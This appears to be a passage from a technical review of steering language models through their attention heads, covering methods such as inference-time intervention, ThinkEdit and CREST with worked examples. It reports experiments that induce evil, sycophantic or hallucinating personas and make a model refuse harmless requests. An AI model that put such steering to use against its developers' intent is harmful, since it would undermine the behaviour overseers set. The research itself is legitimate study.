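Another approach is to look at which words a head promotes. A model's last matrix contains a direction for each token in its vocabulary, and moving the residual stream along that direction makes the token more likely. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) try to rebuild each head's output from a small number of these directions.

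One method records an attention head's output for many prompts and finds the single token direction that best matches all the outputs together. It fits the outputs with that direction, subtracts the fit, and looks for the direction that best matches the remainder. After each new choice, it refits all the directions chosen so far. In Mistral 7B, the top tokens for one head were "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February". For another, they were "COVID", "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden" and "Clinton".

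To find heads for a particular concept, Basile and colleagues typically choose 50 directions, all for words on a relevant list, such as colours. They score each head by the fraction of the variation in its output that these directions explain. Suppose a head's outputs for two prompts are (3, 0, 1) and (2, 0, −1), and the direction for "red" is (1, 0, 0). The squares of the six output numbers add up to 15, and "red" accounts for 9 + 4 = 13 of that total, or 87%.

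Basile and colleagues caution that an incomplete word list can lead to selecting the wrong heads and that a sum of directions may not capture everything a head encodes. The score is also a poor measure of a head that prepares information for later layers without promoting any relevant words itself.

### Learning a set of heads together

Scoring heads separately can miss a group that only has an effect together. A learned mask selects the whole group at once. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used one to study whether a model can tell that someone has altered its activations. They added a concept vector at one of ten positions in a prompt, or at none, and asked the model which position had changed. To find the heads that affect whether the model reports a change at all, they combined a clean run with an altered one:

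z = z_clean + m (z_altered − z_clean)

Here z is a head's output, and m is 1 for heads in the mask and 0 for the rest. Training adjusts the mask to make the model more likely to report a change, but always keeps exactly 32 heads in it. A second mask does the reverse, putting clean outputs into an altered run to suppress the report.

The 32 heads changed the models' reports more than random sets of 32 from the same layers. The selected heads were 2.8% of all heads in Qwen3 4B, 3.1% in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.2% in Gemma 3 12B, but the selection was less sparse than these percentages suggest. In Llama, the search covered only layers 13 to 16, which contain 128 heads, so the mask included a quarter of the candidates.

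Nam and colleagues multiply each head's output by a gate that can take any value between 0 and 1. They freeze the model's weights and train the gates to make correct answers more probable, once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once with a slight pressure towards 0. A head helps with the task if its gate stays near 1 both times, and interferes if its gate stays near 0 both times. If the gate follows the pressure, the head makes little difference. The method needs only one number per head and takes minutes to fit, but its results can vary between runs.

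### What can be changed in a head

Once researchers have chosen a head, they can edit its output, its output matrix, or the attention weights that determine which tokens it copies from. Suppose again that a head gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to two tokens with values (10, 0) and (0, 10), so its output r is (9, 1). For simplicity, assume the output matrix W leaves r unchanged.

| Edit | Operation | Contribution to the stream |
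|---|---|---|
| None | | (9, 1) |
| Zero the head | r ← 0 | (0, 0) |
| Halve it | r ← 0.5r | (4.5, 0.5) |
| Flip its sign | r ← −r | (−9, −1) |
| Add a vector | r ← r + (0, 5) | (9, 6) |
| Swap the attention weights | (0.9, 0.1) → (0.1, 0.9) | (1, 9) |
| Remove v = (1, 0) from the output matrix | W ← W − v(vᵀW)/(vᵀv) | (0, 1) |

Zeroing, rescaling and flipping all multiply a head's output by a number, so they can only strengthen, weaken or reverse what the head already writes to the residual stream. Flipping is the harshest of the three edits shown, because it moves the stream twice as far as zeroing does. Adding a vector to the output can make the head write something new.

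Attention weights must sum to one, so researchers usually edit the match scores from which the model computes them. Adding δ to a token's score multiplies its weight, relative to the others, by e^δ. In the example, adding about 4.4 to the second token's score multiplies its relative weight by 81, which changes the weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9. Zou, Sun and colleagues altered one position and made one or two heads attend to the token after a different position. That other position then became the model's most common answer.

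*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) set heads' attention between chosen pairs of related tokens to 0.99, which improved translation for some heads. This kind of edit requires knowing which tokens the head should connect.

Editing the output matrix makes the change permanent. After the edit in the last row of the table, the head can no longer write anything along v, whatever the input. ThinkEdit makes this kind of edit to discourage overly short reasoning, while CREST suppresses directions in chosen heads' outputs at run time.

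### Inference-time intervention

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li et al., 2023) is the best-known early example of head steering. Its goal was to make models answer TruthfulQA questions more truthfully. Li and co-workers trained one probe for each of the 1,024 heads in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The best probe distinguished true answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

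They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, just under 5% of the total. For each one, they took the direction θ from the average output on false answers to the average output on true ones, and measured σ, the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction. At every new token, the edit is

r ← r + ασθ

Multiplying by σ scales the push to each head's normal variation along θ. With the paper's setting of α = 15, a head with a standard deviation of 0.1 along θ gets a push of 1.5, and one with a standard deviation of 0.4 gets a push of 6. Fifteen standard deviations is far outside a head's normal range, but the other 976 heads receive no direct push.

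On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the edit raised truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1%. Part of such a gain can come from the model being less helpful, since a model that declines to comment never says anything false. Li and co-workers found that stronger pushes reduced helpfulness further and recommended tuning α to balance it against truthfulness.

This method adds the same vector for every input, so it is static steering applied to a smaller part of the model, and a developer can make it permanent by changing the layer's bias.

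### Reversing the heads that promote toxic words

Basile and colleagues tested their selection method on toxic text from Mistral 7B, using two collections of prompts designed to provoke it. They had another model list the toxic words in Mistral's answers, used some of those words to rank the heads, and flipped the sign of the top 8, 16 or 32. A classifier then counted the toxic answers. For comparison, they flipped ten random sets of other heads instead, with the same number from each layer.

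| Toxic answers, as a share of the unedited number | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts, chosen heads | 83% | 67% | 66% |
| RealToxicityPrompts, random heads | 102% | 100% | 113% |
| Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, chosen heads | 83% | 68% | 49% |
| Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, random heads | 97% | 95% | 95% |

In the control, flipping random heads in the same layers had little effect or made the text more toxic, which suggests that flipping the chosen 32 did not reduce toxicity just by damaging the model. Flipping the chosen heads also reduced the use of toxic words that Basile and colleagues had not used to select the heads. These words fell to 72% and 56% of their original frequency on the two collections, so the chosen heads covered more than the exact words on the list.

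Still, at least half of the toxic answers remained in nearly every case. Both measures in this test were of toxicity, not usefulness. A simpler method, which ranks heads by the average score they give to the listed words, also achieved much of the reduction. With 32 heads, it left 71% and 68% of the toxic answers.

Basile and colleagues edited a model that captions photographs and checked the quality of its captions. Flipping 16 heads linked to colours turned "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" into "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". Over the whole test, this cut colour words to 18% of their usual number, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed at 91% of its original value. Multiplying the outputs of 32 colour heads by five produced 2.4 times as many colour words, with quality at 89%.

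### Three heads that change a model's style

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) asked whether editing heads harms the text less than editing the residual stream. They built steering vectors for six personas, such as evil, sycophantic and humorous, by comparing a model's activations under instructions that encouraged each persona with those under instructions that discouraged it. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the persona's direction in the stream changed sharply after the attention block of layer 20, then stayed about the same through the last layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this change came at layer 14.

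They then worked out how much each head in that layer contributed. The layer's persona vector is the sum of the contributions c from its heads, and a head's score is the dot product of its own contribution with that sum:

sᵢ = cᵢ · (c₁ + c₂ + …)

If three heads contribute (3, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 0), the sum is (3, 1) and the scores are 9, 4 and −3. The scores always add up to the squared length of the sum, which is 10 here. The head with the negative score pushes against the persona.

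In both models, the same three heads had the highest scores for all six personas. Izawa and colleagues named them "style modulation heads". To compare them with other places to steer, they tried many steering strengths at each location and had GPT-4.1 mini rate every answer from 0 to 100, separately for persona and coherence. They calculated the average persona score that each location could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. When they steered Qwen to be humorous, this score was 17.8 in the residual stream after the feed-forward block, 29.6 in the stream after the attention block, and 60.7 in the three heads.

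The three heads did best in 11 of 12 tests of inducing or suppressing a persona on Qwen, and in 9 of 12 on Llama. The exceptions on Llama were inducing evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For inducing hallucination, the heads scored 38.5 and the stream after the attention block scored 56.3. Izawa and colleagues think harmful behaviour may draw on more of the model than style does.

An ablation test supports the link between these heads and personas. Izawa and colleagues instructed Qwen to adopt a persona and zeroed the high-scoring heads in layer 20, then those in layers 15 and 19 as well. Persona scores fell sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores held steady. Zeroing random heads had no such effect on persona scores. The heads in layers 15 and 19 also appear to contribute, so the persona does not seem to depend on three heads alone. Izawa and colleagues found similar heads spread over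 several layers in two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B.

### When choosing the right heads matters

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared several ways of choosing heads on the same three tasks. The refusal task was to make a model refuse a harmless request, such as one for instructions on planting a flower, as if it were about planting a bomb. In the sycophancy task, a user said they loved a haiku and asked for a critique, and the goal was to make the model criticise it as it would for a user who hated it. The third task was to make the model answer in verse. An answer counted as a success only if a judge model gave it the top rating for the target behaviour, relevance and fluency.

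The experiments covered three models of 10 to 14 billion parameters, ten steering strengths, and twelve fractions of heads, from 1% to 100%. The table gives the success rate of adding a difference-in-means vector to each chosen head, averaged over all models, strengths and fractions.

| How the heads were chosen | Refusal | Less sycophancy | Verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping outputs between runs | 42% | 76% | 36% |
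| Zeroing one head at a time | 29% | 69% | 26% |
| Probes | 31% | 67% | 15% |
| At random | 22% | 59% | 14% |

These averages include many settings that were too weak or too strong. At the best settings, steering at most 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time in every case except refusal on the model SOLAR. The averages are still useful for comparing the methods, and swapping outputs comes first on all three tasks. For verse, steering the heads with the best probes worked barely better than steering random ones, which fits the warning that a model may not use information that a probe can detect.

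Which method chooses the best heads depends on the edit, however. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues replaced each head's output with an average from the verse prompts, probes chose better heads than swapping did in two of the three models. Choosing heads by mediation mattered less when they trained the edit on example answers. At least one mediation method beat the probes or the random choice in 44% of comparisons with the trained edit, compared with 94% with simple vector addition.

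For sycophancy, the choice of heads mattered little. Steering a random 3% of the heads in Qwen 1.5 14B could succeed every time. Steering all the heads at once also worked on some tasks, but the strength had to be set more carefully. On the refusal task, it succeeded 94% of the time in Qwen at a strength of 1 and only 6% of the time at a strength of 2. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues conclude that a simple two-way choice may not need carefully selected heads. They hope that selection will matter more for harder goals, such as controlling several concepts at once, but they didn't test this.

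The main results probably overstate how well the steering works, because the same 50 pairs of prompts were used to choose the heads, build the vectors and measure success. On prompts from other datasets, success fell to 10–30% for sycophancy, 40–80% for refusal and 20–80% for verse.

### Is there such a thing as "the head for X"?

Models can often do without any particular head, which is the main objection to calling a head that passes one of these tests the refusal head or the verse head. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed 96 heads from a translation model one at a time. Only eight removals made a statistically significant difference, and four of those improved the translations. Removing the least important 20% of the model's heads together caused no noticeable loss, nor did removing 40% of BERT's. Performance fell quickly when more heads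 were removed.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used learned gates to remove 38 of the 48 heads in a translation model's encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. The model's BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, fell by only 0.15 points. The gates removed the heads with clear linguistic roles last. This suggests that a model can contain specialised heads alongside many others that contribute little to a given task.

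The redundancy of heads also varies between layers of the same model. Michel and colleagues could reduce most layers to a single head with little loss, but doing this to the last layer that connects the source sentence to the translation lowered the BLEU score of 36 by more than 13 points.

Newer models also seem to have several sets of heads that can do the same job, so a successful search may find only one of them. Nam and colleagues fitted their gates ten times for each task, from different random starting values. For questions about syntax, 68.5% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B counted as helpful in at least one run, but only 1.4% did in all ten. For mathematics, the figures were 75.0% and 25.3%. Each run found a set of heads that was good enough, and whether a head was needed depended on which others were active.

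A head can do more than one job. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that helps a model continue sequences, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday", and also helps it form acronyms. Flipping that head to stop a model from counting would probably affect its acronyms too. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) looked for such heads in GPT-2 small with a tool that breaks activations into simpler features. A head's ten main features were all closely related in only 14 of the model's 144 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads have at least two functions. This is an estimate, because the tool can miss a general pattern connecting features that look different.

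The name researchers give a head may also be too narrow. Basile and colleagues found that flipping heads chosen for reading digits also made a model much worse at recognising traffic signs, many of which contain numbers. The machine-translation study found a few heads where redirecting attention improved several unrelated aspects of translation.

Some heads have a specific, measurable role. In the introspection study, replacing the output of one or two heads reduced the model's accuracy at naming the altered position far more than replacing any other head did. Redirecting those heads' attention changed which position the model named, though this effect was weaker in Gemma and varied with how the prompt labelled the positions.

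An edit can also succeed without anyone knowing what the heads do. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) trained a system to predict from a code-writing model's attention patterns whether its next prediction would be correct. Removing some of the heads the system linked to errors raised accuracy by up to 13.6%, but removing too many made performance collapse.

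## Can these edits control how long and how a model reasons?

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers. Every token takes time and computing power, so the chain should ideally be no longer than the problem requires. Sometimes models stop after a few sentences and get an easy problem wrong. At other times they find the answer early, then check it repeatedly or start over with another method.

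Most of the experiments on these two faults use the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. The company DeepSeek made them by training Qwen and Llama models to reason like its much larger model, R1.

Sun, Yan and Weng (2025), in *ThinkEdit*, found that the distilled models often did worse when they reasoned briefly, with accuracy dropping by about 20% on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics. But their detailed results show that the effect depends on the test. The 8B model got 85.5% of the Level 5 problems right overall, and 78.6% when its reasoning was among the shortest 5%. On GSM8K's school problems, the corresponding figures were 82.3% and 88.9%.

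The opposite fault wastes effort more often than it causes errors. In *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a problem that the 1.5B model solved in 17 steps. It still got the right answer in 12 steps when they steered it away from changing its approach, and in 45 when they steered it toward changing it.

### A direction for the length of reasoning

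ThinkEdit deals with reasoning that is too short. To find what controls length, Sun and colleagues had each model solve 2,000 problems from GSM8K's training set. They put chains of thought longer than 1,000 tokens in one group and those under 100 tokens in another, and left out everything in between. For each layer, they averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of each chain, then over all the chains in a group, and subtracted:

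v = mean(long) − mean(short)

This resembles contrastive activation addition, except that the examples aren't paired. The two groups contain answers to different problems, so v may also encode whatever made some problems seem to need a longer answer.

Sun and colleagues added αv at every layer, with α between −0.08 and 0.08, to check that v affects length. In all three models they tried, chains of thought grew longer as α rose. Pushing towards short reasoning lowered accuracy, but pushing towards long reasoning did not reliably raise it. On 200 GSM8K problems, the 8B model gained about 10 percentage points from longer reasoning, while the 1.5B model lost about 10. On 140 Level 5 problems, a moderate push sometimes raised accuracy and a strong one often lowered it.

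The direction also seems to change the style of the reasoning. In one problem, 20% of a dance class of 20 students take contemporary dance, 25% of the rest take jazz, and everyone else takes hip-hop. With α = −0.04, the chain of thought only listed the steps, such as taking 20% of the total to find the number of contemporary dancers. The model did all the arithmetic in its final answer, which correctly gave 60% for hip-hop. Without steering, these models usually work through the numbers as they reason. A model that plans without calculating can't catch arithmetic errors before it answers, which may be why brief reasoning leads to mistakes.

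### Removing the direction from a few heads

Steering every layer with a fixed vector lengthens all answers, including those that are already long enough. ThinkEdit instead changes a few attention heads permanently. Let s be the unit vector that points towards short reasoning, so s = −v/‖v‖. Each head's score is the dot product of s with the head's average contribution to the residual stream during short chains of thought:

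score = mean contribution · s

If s = (1, 0) and two heads contribute (2, 1) and (−1, 3) on average, their scores are 2 and −1, and only the first pushes towards short reasoning. Few heads had high scores, and most of these were in the middle layers, where steering one layer at a time had also had the largest effect. Sun and colleagues edited the top 4%, which is about 41 of the 1,024 heads in the 8B model. The edit changes each head's output matrix W:

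W ← W(I − ssᵀ)

Here I is the identity matrix, and each row of W is a direction in which the head can write. Multiplying W by I − ssᵀ subtracts from each row the part that lies along s. For example, if s = (1, 0), the row (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). This is the same operation as removing a direction from the output matrix in the table of head edits above, with rows and columns exchanged.

The amount removed still varies with the input. Suppose this row is the head's whole output matrix. If the head computes the value 2, its contribution changes from (6, 8) to (0, 8), a difference of 6. If it computes 0.5, the contribution changes from (1.5, 2) to (0, 2), a difference of 1.5. The edit also stops the head from pushing along this direction when that would have helped. For a value of −1, the original head contributes (−3, −4), which pushes towards longer reasoning, while the edited head contributes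 (0, −4).

### Where ThinkEdit raises accuracy

Sun and colleagues ran each test ten times and averaged the results. The table shows accuracy before and after editing 4% of the heads.

| Test | 1.5B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.2 → 84.6% | 82.3 → 89.4% | 90.8 → 93.8% | 93.0 → 95.3% |
| MMLU elementary mathematics | 68.5 → 90.7% | 96.0 → 96.2% | 95.1 → 96.6% | 95.9 → 98.0% |
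| MATH Level 1 | 93.0 → 93.7% | 93.5 → 94.4% | 96.3 → 96.4% | 96.4 → 96.0% |
| MATH Level 5 | 75.5 → 75.1% | 85.5 → 86.5% | 90.3 → 91.0% | 91.3 → 91.3% |
| MATH-500 | 82.2 → 82.2% | 87.3 → 88.1% | 91.5 → 91.9% | 91.6 → 91.6% |

Accuracy on GSM8K improved in every model, and the 8B model improved most. Editing only 2% of its heads raised accuracy to 89.0%, and editing 8% raised it to 90.2%, so the share mattered little. Sun and colleagues built the direction from GSM8K answers, so one would expect it to work best on this test. On Level 5 the changes ranged from −0.4 to +1.0 points, about as large as the variation between runs.

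The largest gain in the table, 22 points on MMLU for the 1.5B model, comes partly from better formatting. Sun and colleagues read the answers and found that the unedited model sometimes ignored the multiple-choice format, so its answers were marked wrong. The edited model followed the format more reliably, which is a real improvement but not evidence of better mathematics.

This one result strongly affects the average. Sun and colleagues' published abstract gives an overall gain of 3.34%. The fifteen results for the three smaller models in the table average 2.9 points, or 1.5 points without the 1.5B model's MMLU score. The abstract also gives a gain of 6.39% for short reasoning, which matches the average over the shortest 5% of answers. Sun and colleagues ranked each model's answers separately, so the shortest answers before and after the edit come from different problems. This figure would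 therefore also rise if the edit made a model reason briefly only about easier problems.

### Is it the extra length that helps?

On average across all tests and models, ThinkEdit hardly changed the length of reasoning. But on GSM8K, where accuracy improved most consistently, it made chains of thought about 50% longer. The 8B model's average rose from 597 to 928 tokens. On Level 5, the 1.5B model's average fell from 6,360 to 5,522 tokens, and its accuracy barely changed.

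The gain on GSM8K also extended beyond very short reasoning. Accuracy on the shortest fifth of the 8B model's answers rose from 85.8% to 94.7%, but this accounts for only 1.8 points of the model's 7.2-point overall gain. The remaining three-quarters came from longer answers.

A simpler way to lengthen reasoning is to add the word "Wait" when the model stops, so that it continues. Sun and colleagues did this whenever a chain of thought had fewer than 500 tokens. This raised the 8B model's accuracy on GSM8K from 82.3% to 84.3%, compared with 89.4% for ThinkEdit.

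The shortest chains of thought make a better comparison, because "Wait" made them longer than the lightest version of ThinkEdit did, which edits 2% of the heads. With "Wait", the shortest 5% of the 8B model's chains averaged 132 tokens, and 88.2% of the answers were right. With ThinkEdit, they averaged 93 tokens, and 97.1% of the answers were right. Extra tokens alone therefore don't explain the improvement. The dance class example suggests that the edit may make the model more likely to do its calculations in the chain of thought, but Sun and colleagues did not test this separately.

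ThinkEdit also helps less when a model already reasons at length. Sun and colleagues name this as its main limitation, which is consistent with the results for the 32B model. That model gained about 2 points on each of the two elementary tests and did not improve on the three sets of MATH problems.

### CREST: finding heads linked to second thoughts

Zhang and colleagues' CREST method addresses reasoning that returns to earlier points. It splits a chain of thought into steps at blank lines. It labels a step "non-linear" if the step contains one of ten words or phrases, such as "Wait", "Alternatively", "hold on" or "another approach", and linear otherwise.

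Zhang and colleagues then trained a probe on each attention head's output at the blank line to distinguish the two kinds of step. In the 1.5B model, the best probes were more than 85% accurate. When the researchers repeated the procedure on randomly chosen tokens, accuracy was close to chance. They called the heads with the most accurate probes "cognitive heads".

The name may be too strong. The labels come from a list of ten phrases, so a head that only detects that "Wait" appeared a few tokens earlier would get a high score. A model can also change its approach without using any of these phrases, or write "Wait" without reconsidering anything.

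An intervention gave better evidence that the heads matter. For each of the 7% of heads with the most accurate probes, Zhang and colleagues averaged the head's output over all non-linear steps to get a vector v. After each step, they subtracted a multiple of v from the head's output. On 100 problems, where the unsteered model averaged 22.8 steps, the number of steps rose or fell depending on the edit's sign and strength. Applying the same edit to the 7% of heads with the least accurate probes made little difference.

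Because the vector v is an average rather than a difference between two averages, it includes anything the head outputs on every step, linear or not, as well as what is special about second thoughts. CREST tries to clean it up by finding the relatively few directions that contain most of the step-to-step variation in the outputs of a layer's heads, and keeping only the part of v that lies along them. Every head in a layer uses the same directions, which keeps their vectors comparable. This filtering removes directions in which the activations hardly vary, but it doesn't separate second thoughts from other things that vary between steps.

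### Rotating an activation instead of pushing it

In its final form, CREST has no steering strength to tune. It removes all of the head's output along v, then stretches what remains back to the original length. With v scaled to length 1 and x standing for the head's output, the edit has two steps:

y = x − (x·v) v

x ← y · ‖x‖ / ‖y‖

If x = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the first step gives y = (0, 4), the same result as ThinkEdit's operation on these numbers. The second step stretches y to (0, 5) to restore x's original length of 5, so the activation has rotated away from v without becoming shorter.

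Zhang and colleagues preserve the length because activations in language models sometimes have extreme values, and large changes in length can make generation unstable. But the stretching is also risky because it can greatly amplify a small remainder. If x = (5, 0.1), almost all of it lies along v, so the first step leaves only (0, 0.1), and restoring the length multiplies that by about 50.

CREST makes the edit only at the blank line that ends each step, where the model predicts how the next step begins and would otherwise write "Wait" or "Alternatively". This is a form of dynamic steering, since the blank lines determine when the edit happens and the activation determines how much is removed. CREST doesn't check whether a second thought would be useful, so it discourages necessary corrections as much as pointless ones.

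### How many tokens CREST saves

The table gives results for two of the distilled models. Token counts are averages per problem. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions.

| Test | Problems | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 84.0 → 84.8% | 5,497 → 4,106 | 91.6 → 92.4% | 4,020 → 2,661 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 20.0 → 30.0% | 15,974 → 11,101 | 43.3 → 43.3% | 12,139 → 8,083 |
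| AIME 2022–24 | 90 | 17.8 → 20.0% | 17,034 → 13,388 | 44.4 → 44.4% | 13,709 → 9,488 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 72.5 → 90.0% | 8,951 → 5,584 | 87.5 → 92.5% | 5,912 → 3,937 |

The savings are consistent, between 21% and 38% in all eight cases, and accuracy never fell. The gains in accuracy are much less certain. The headline gain of 17.5 points on AMC 2023 is seven problems out of 40. Nearly all the scores match whole numbers of problems, which suggests that each model attempted each problem once. Because the models choose their words partly at random, a second run could change the AMC score by several problems.

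Such gains can be fragile. In the comparison above, the 1.5B model's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose by 10 points, or three problems. In a second comparison in the same paper, it rose from 17.0% to 20.3%, or about one problem.

CREST saved fewer tokens on larger models. On the AIME problems, it cut token use by 15% to 19% for the distilled 32B model and by about 9% for Qwen3 30B. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B used 8% fewer tokens on AIME 2022–24 and about 23% fewer on AIME 2025, where its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems. In some failures, both with and without CREST, the model repeated itself until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a rule that stops the model when it gets stuck.

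One simpler method lowers the probability of words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" without touching any activations. CREST used fewer tokens than this method in all eight cases in the table and matched or beat its accuracy in seven, so editing the heads does more than make a few words less likely. Another simpler method, Dynasor, stops the reasoning once the model's provisional answers agree. Dynasor did better than CREST on MATH-500 with the 1.5B model, scoring 89.0% with 3,267 tokens, but it scored well below CREST on AMC 2023 with both models.

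### How selective is the edit?

Zhang and colleagues tried steering different shares of the attention heads on AIME 2022–24. Steering about 38% gave the best balance of accuracy and length in both the 1.5B and 7B models, and they used this share from then on. This is far more than the small set of specialised heads that the term "cognitive heads" suggests, though the probes may still rank the heads usefully.

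Choosing the share using AIME 2022–24 also makes that test a poor measure of how CREST performs on new problems. But one model gained only 2.2 points on it and the other gained nothing, so the choice can't have inflated accuracy there by much.

Zhang and colleagues say they calibrated the probes and head vectors on 500 training examples from MATH-500, but MATH-500 is itself a test set of 500 problems. If they used those problems, they calibrated on the whole of one of their tests. This would be less serious than training on the test, because the calibration uses only the model's own reasoning, not the correct answers. The results on competition problems aren't affected, because those problems come from other sources.

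### From mathematics to code, science and planning

A stronger test is whether heads and vectors found on mathematics help with other subjects. Zhang and colleagues kept the same vectors and number of heads, and tested two larger models on programming (LiveCodeBench), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and scheduling meetings (Calendar Planning).

| Test | 32B accuracy | 32B tokens | Qwen3 30B accuracy | Qwen3 30B tokens |
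|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022–25 | 62.2 → 63.0% | −16% | 77.5 → 77.5% | −9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 56.3 → 59.3% | −12% | 66.5 → 73.1% | No change |
| GPQA Diamond | 32.3 → 40.9% | −13% | 70.2 → 70.2% | −6% |
| Calendar Planning | 77.1 → 78.7% | −20% | 66.2 → 68.1% | −2% |

The 32B model wrote less in every subject, which suggests that similar heads are involved when it reconsiders a proof, a program or a timetable. Qwen3 30B wrote only slightly less outside mathematics. It improved on programming without writing any less, so cutting redundant text can't fully explain that improvement.

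The largest gain in the table should be read with the most caution. Zhang and colleagues report that the 32B model improved by 26.6% on GPQA, but this is relative to its unsteered score of 32.3%, and the difference is 8.6 points. The unsteered score is also strangely low. Random guessing would score 25%, and DeepSeek's own report on R1 (2025) gives the same model 62.1% on GPQA Diamond. On LiveCodeBench, by contrast, the unsteered score is close to the 57.2% that DeepSeek published.

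The GPQA test setup, perhaps the prompt or the program that extracts the final answer, probably made the unsteered model score far below its ability. Steering could then have raised the score by making the model's answers easier to read, much as ThinkEdit helped the 1.5B model keep to the multiple-choice format. Qwen3 30B, which scored a plausible 70.2% without steering, did not improve on the same questions.

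### Longer or shorter?

ThinkEdit lengthens reasoning and CREST shortens it, yet both can raise accuracy. Much of the difference comes from the problems they were tested on. ThinkEdit helped most on elementary questions, where a model can reason too little, and some chains of thought had fewer than 100 tokens. CREST was tested mostly on harder problems, where a model can reason too much, and the models wrote thousands of tokens for each one.

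Both methods were also tried on the same 1.5B model with MATH-500, and both shortened its reasoning without lowering accuracy. ThinkEdit left accuracy unchanged at 82.2% and shortened the average chain by 10%. CREST raised accuracy by 0.8 points, or four problems, and shortened the chain by 25%. The two tests used different length limits, so their results aren't strictly comparable.

### Vectors for single reasoning behaviours

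Length is a crude target because two chains of thought of the same length can contain very different reasoning. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built separate steering vectors for backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing an idea with an example, and recalling relevant knowledge.

Venhoff and colleagues first compared five distilled reasoning models with five ordinary models on 100 tasks. The reasoning models wrote 27.6 sentences on average, against 14.4 for the ordinary models. A larger share of the reasoning models' sentences backtracked, expressed uncertainty or gave examples, and a smaller share recalled knowledge. Both kinds of model had similar shares of sentences restating the problem and drawing conclusions, so the researchers left these two behaviours out of the steering tests.

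To build the vectors, they collected chains of thought for 500 tasks, from logic puzzles to questions about cause and effect, and had GPT-4o label each passage by behaviour. For each behaviour, they averaged the residual stream over the labelled passages and subtracted the average over the full dataset. They included the token just before each passage because the model switches to the new behaviour there. CREST's vectors, by contrast, come from the ends of non-linear steps, after the model has reconsidered.

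They then used attribution patching, the fast approximation to swapping activations, to estimate which layer was best for each vector to change the model's next token. This was usually a middle layer, such as layer 12 in the 8B model. They ignored the earliest layers, where a vector can resemble the stored vector for a particular word, so a backtracking vector might do little more than make the model write "Wait".

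On 50 new tasks, adding the vector for a behaviour generally made that behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour less common. One task asked for the probability of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards. Without steering, the 14B model's output stated that a deck has 52 cards and 13 hearts. With the knowledge vector added, the output also listed the four suits and included an explanation of when combinations apply.

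These tests measured how often each behaviour appeared, not whether the answers were right, so they can't show whether extra backtracking corrects errors or just adds text. GPT-4o labelled the passages both for building the vectors and for judging the results, and Venhoff and colleagues found that it sometimes mislabelled them. They also cut off every response at 1,000 tokens, so the effect on long chains of thought remains unknown.

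Most of the vectors for the four behaviours pointed in clearly different directions, but those for uncertainty and backtracking were moderately similar. This makes sense because a model often expresses doubt just before it changes its approach. A developer who steers a model to sound more confident may therefore also make it less likely to correct itself.

### The same vector in a model that doesn't backtrack

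*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward et al., July 2025) found that the direction for backtracking exists before a model is trained for reasoning, even though ordinary models rarely backtrack. Ward and co-workers took a direction from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, the base model from which DeepSeek made its distilled 8B model. Adding this direction made the distilled model backtrack more, but not the base model.

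The direction therefore existed before the reasoning training but didn't produce backtracking. The most likely explanation is that this training changed how later parts of the model respond to it. If so, a steering vector can trigger a behavior that a model already has, but it may do nothing in a model that lacks the behavior, even when the same direction is present.

### Choosing a direction for each problem

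ThinkEdit, CREST and the behaviour vectors all use the same directions for every problem. *Prototype-Based Dynamic Steering for Large Language Models* (Kayan and Zhang, 2025) builds a new direction for each problem. It compares a model's activations on prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning with those on neutral prompts. It then groups similar differences into clusters and makes a "prototype" vector from each cluster, instead of averaging all the differences into one vector.

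For a new problem, the method projects the current activation onto the prototypes and combines the results into a steering vector. This vector can differ between problems, depending on which prototypes their activations resemble. No one has to decide in advance which kind of reasoning each problem needs, but the prototypes only cover kinds that appeared in the original prompts.

Kayan and Zhang reported that the edit improved accuracy on GSM8K, on a set of algebra problems and on tasks from BIG-Bench, a broad collection of language model tests. Accuracy also improved when the prompt told the model not to write out its reasoning. A longer chain of thought can't explain that gain, so the edit must also have affected computation that doesn't appear in the text.

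## Can steering make a model disclose what influenced its answer?

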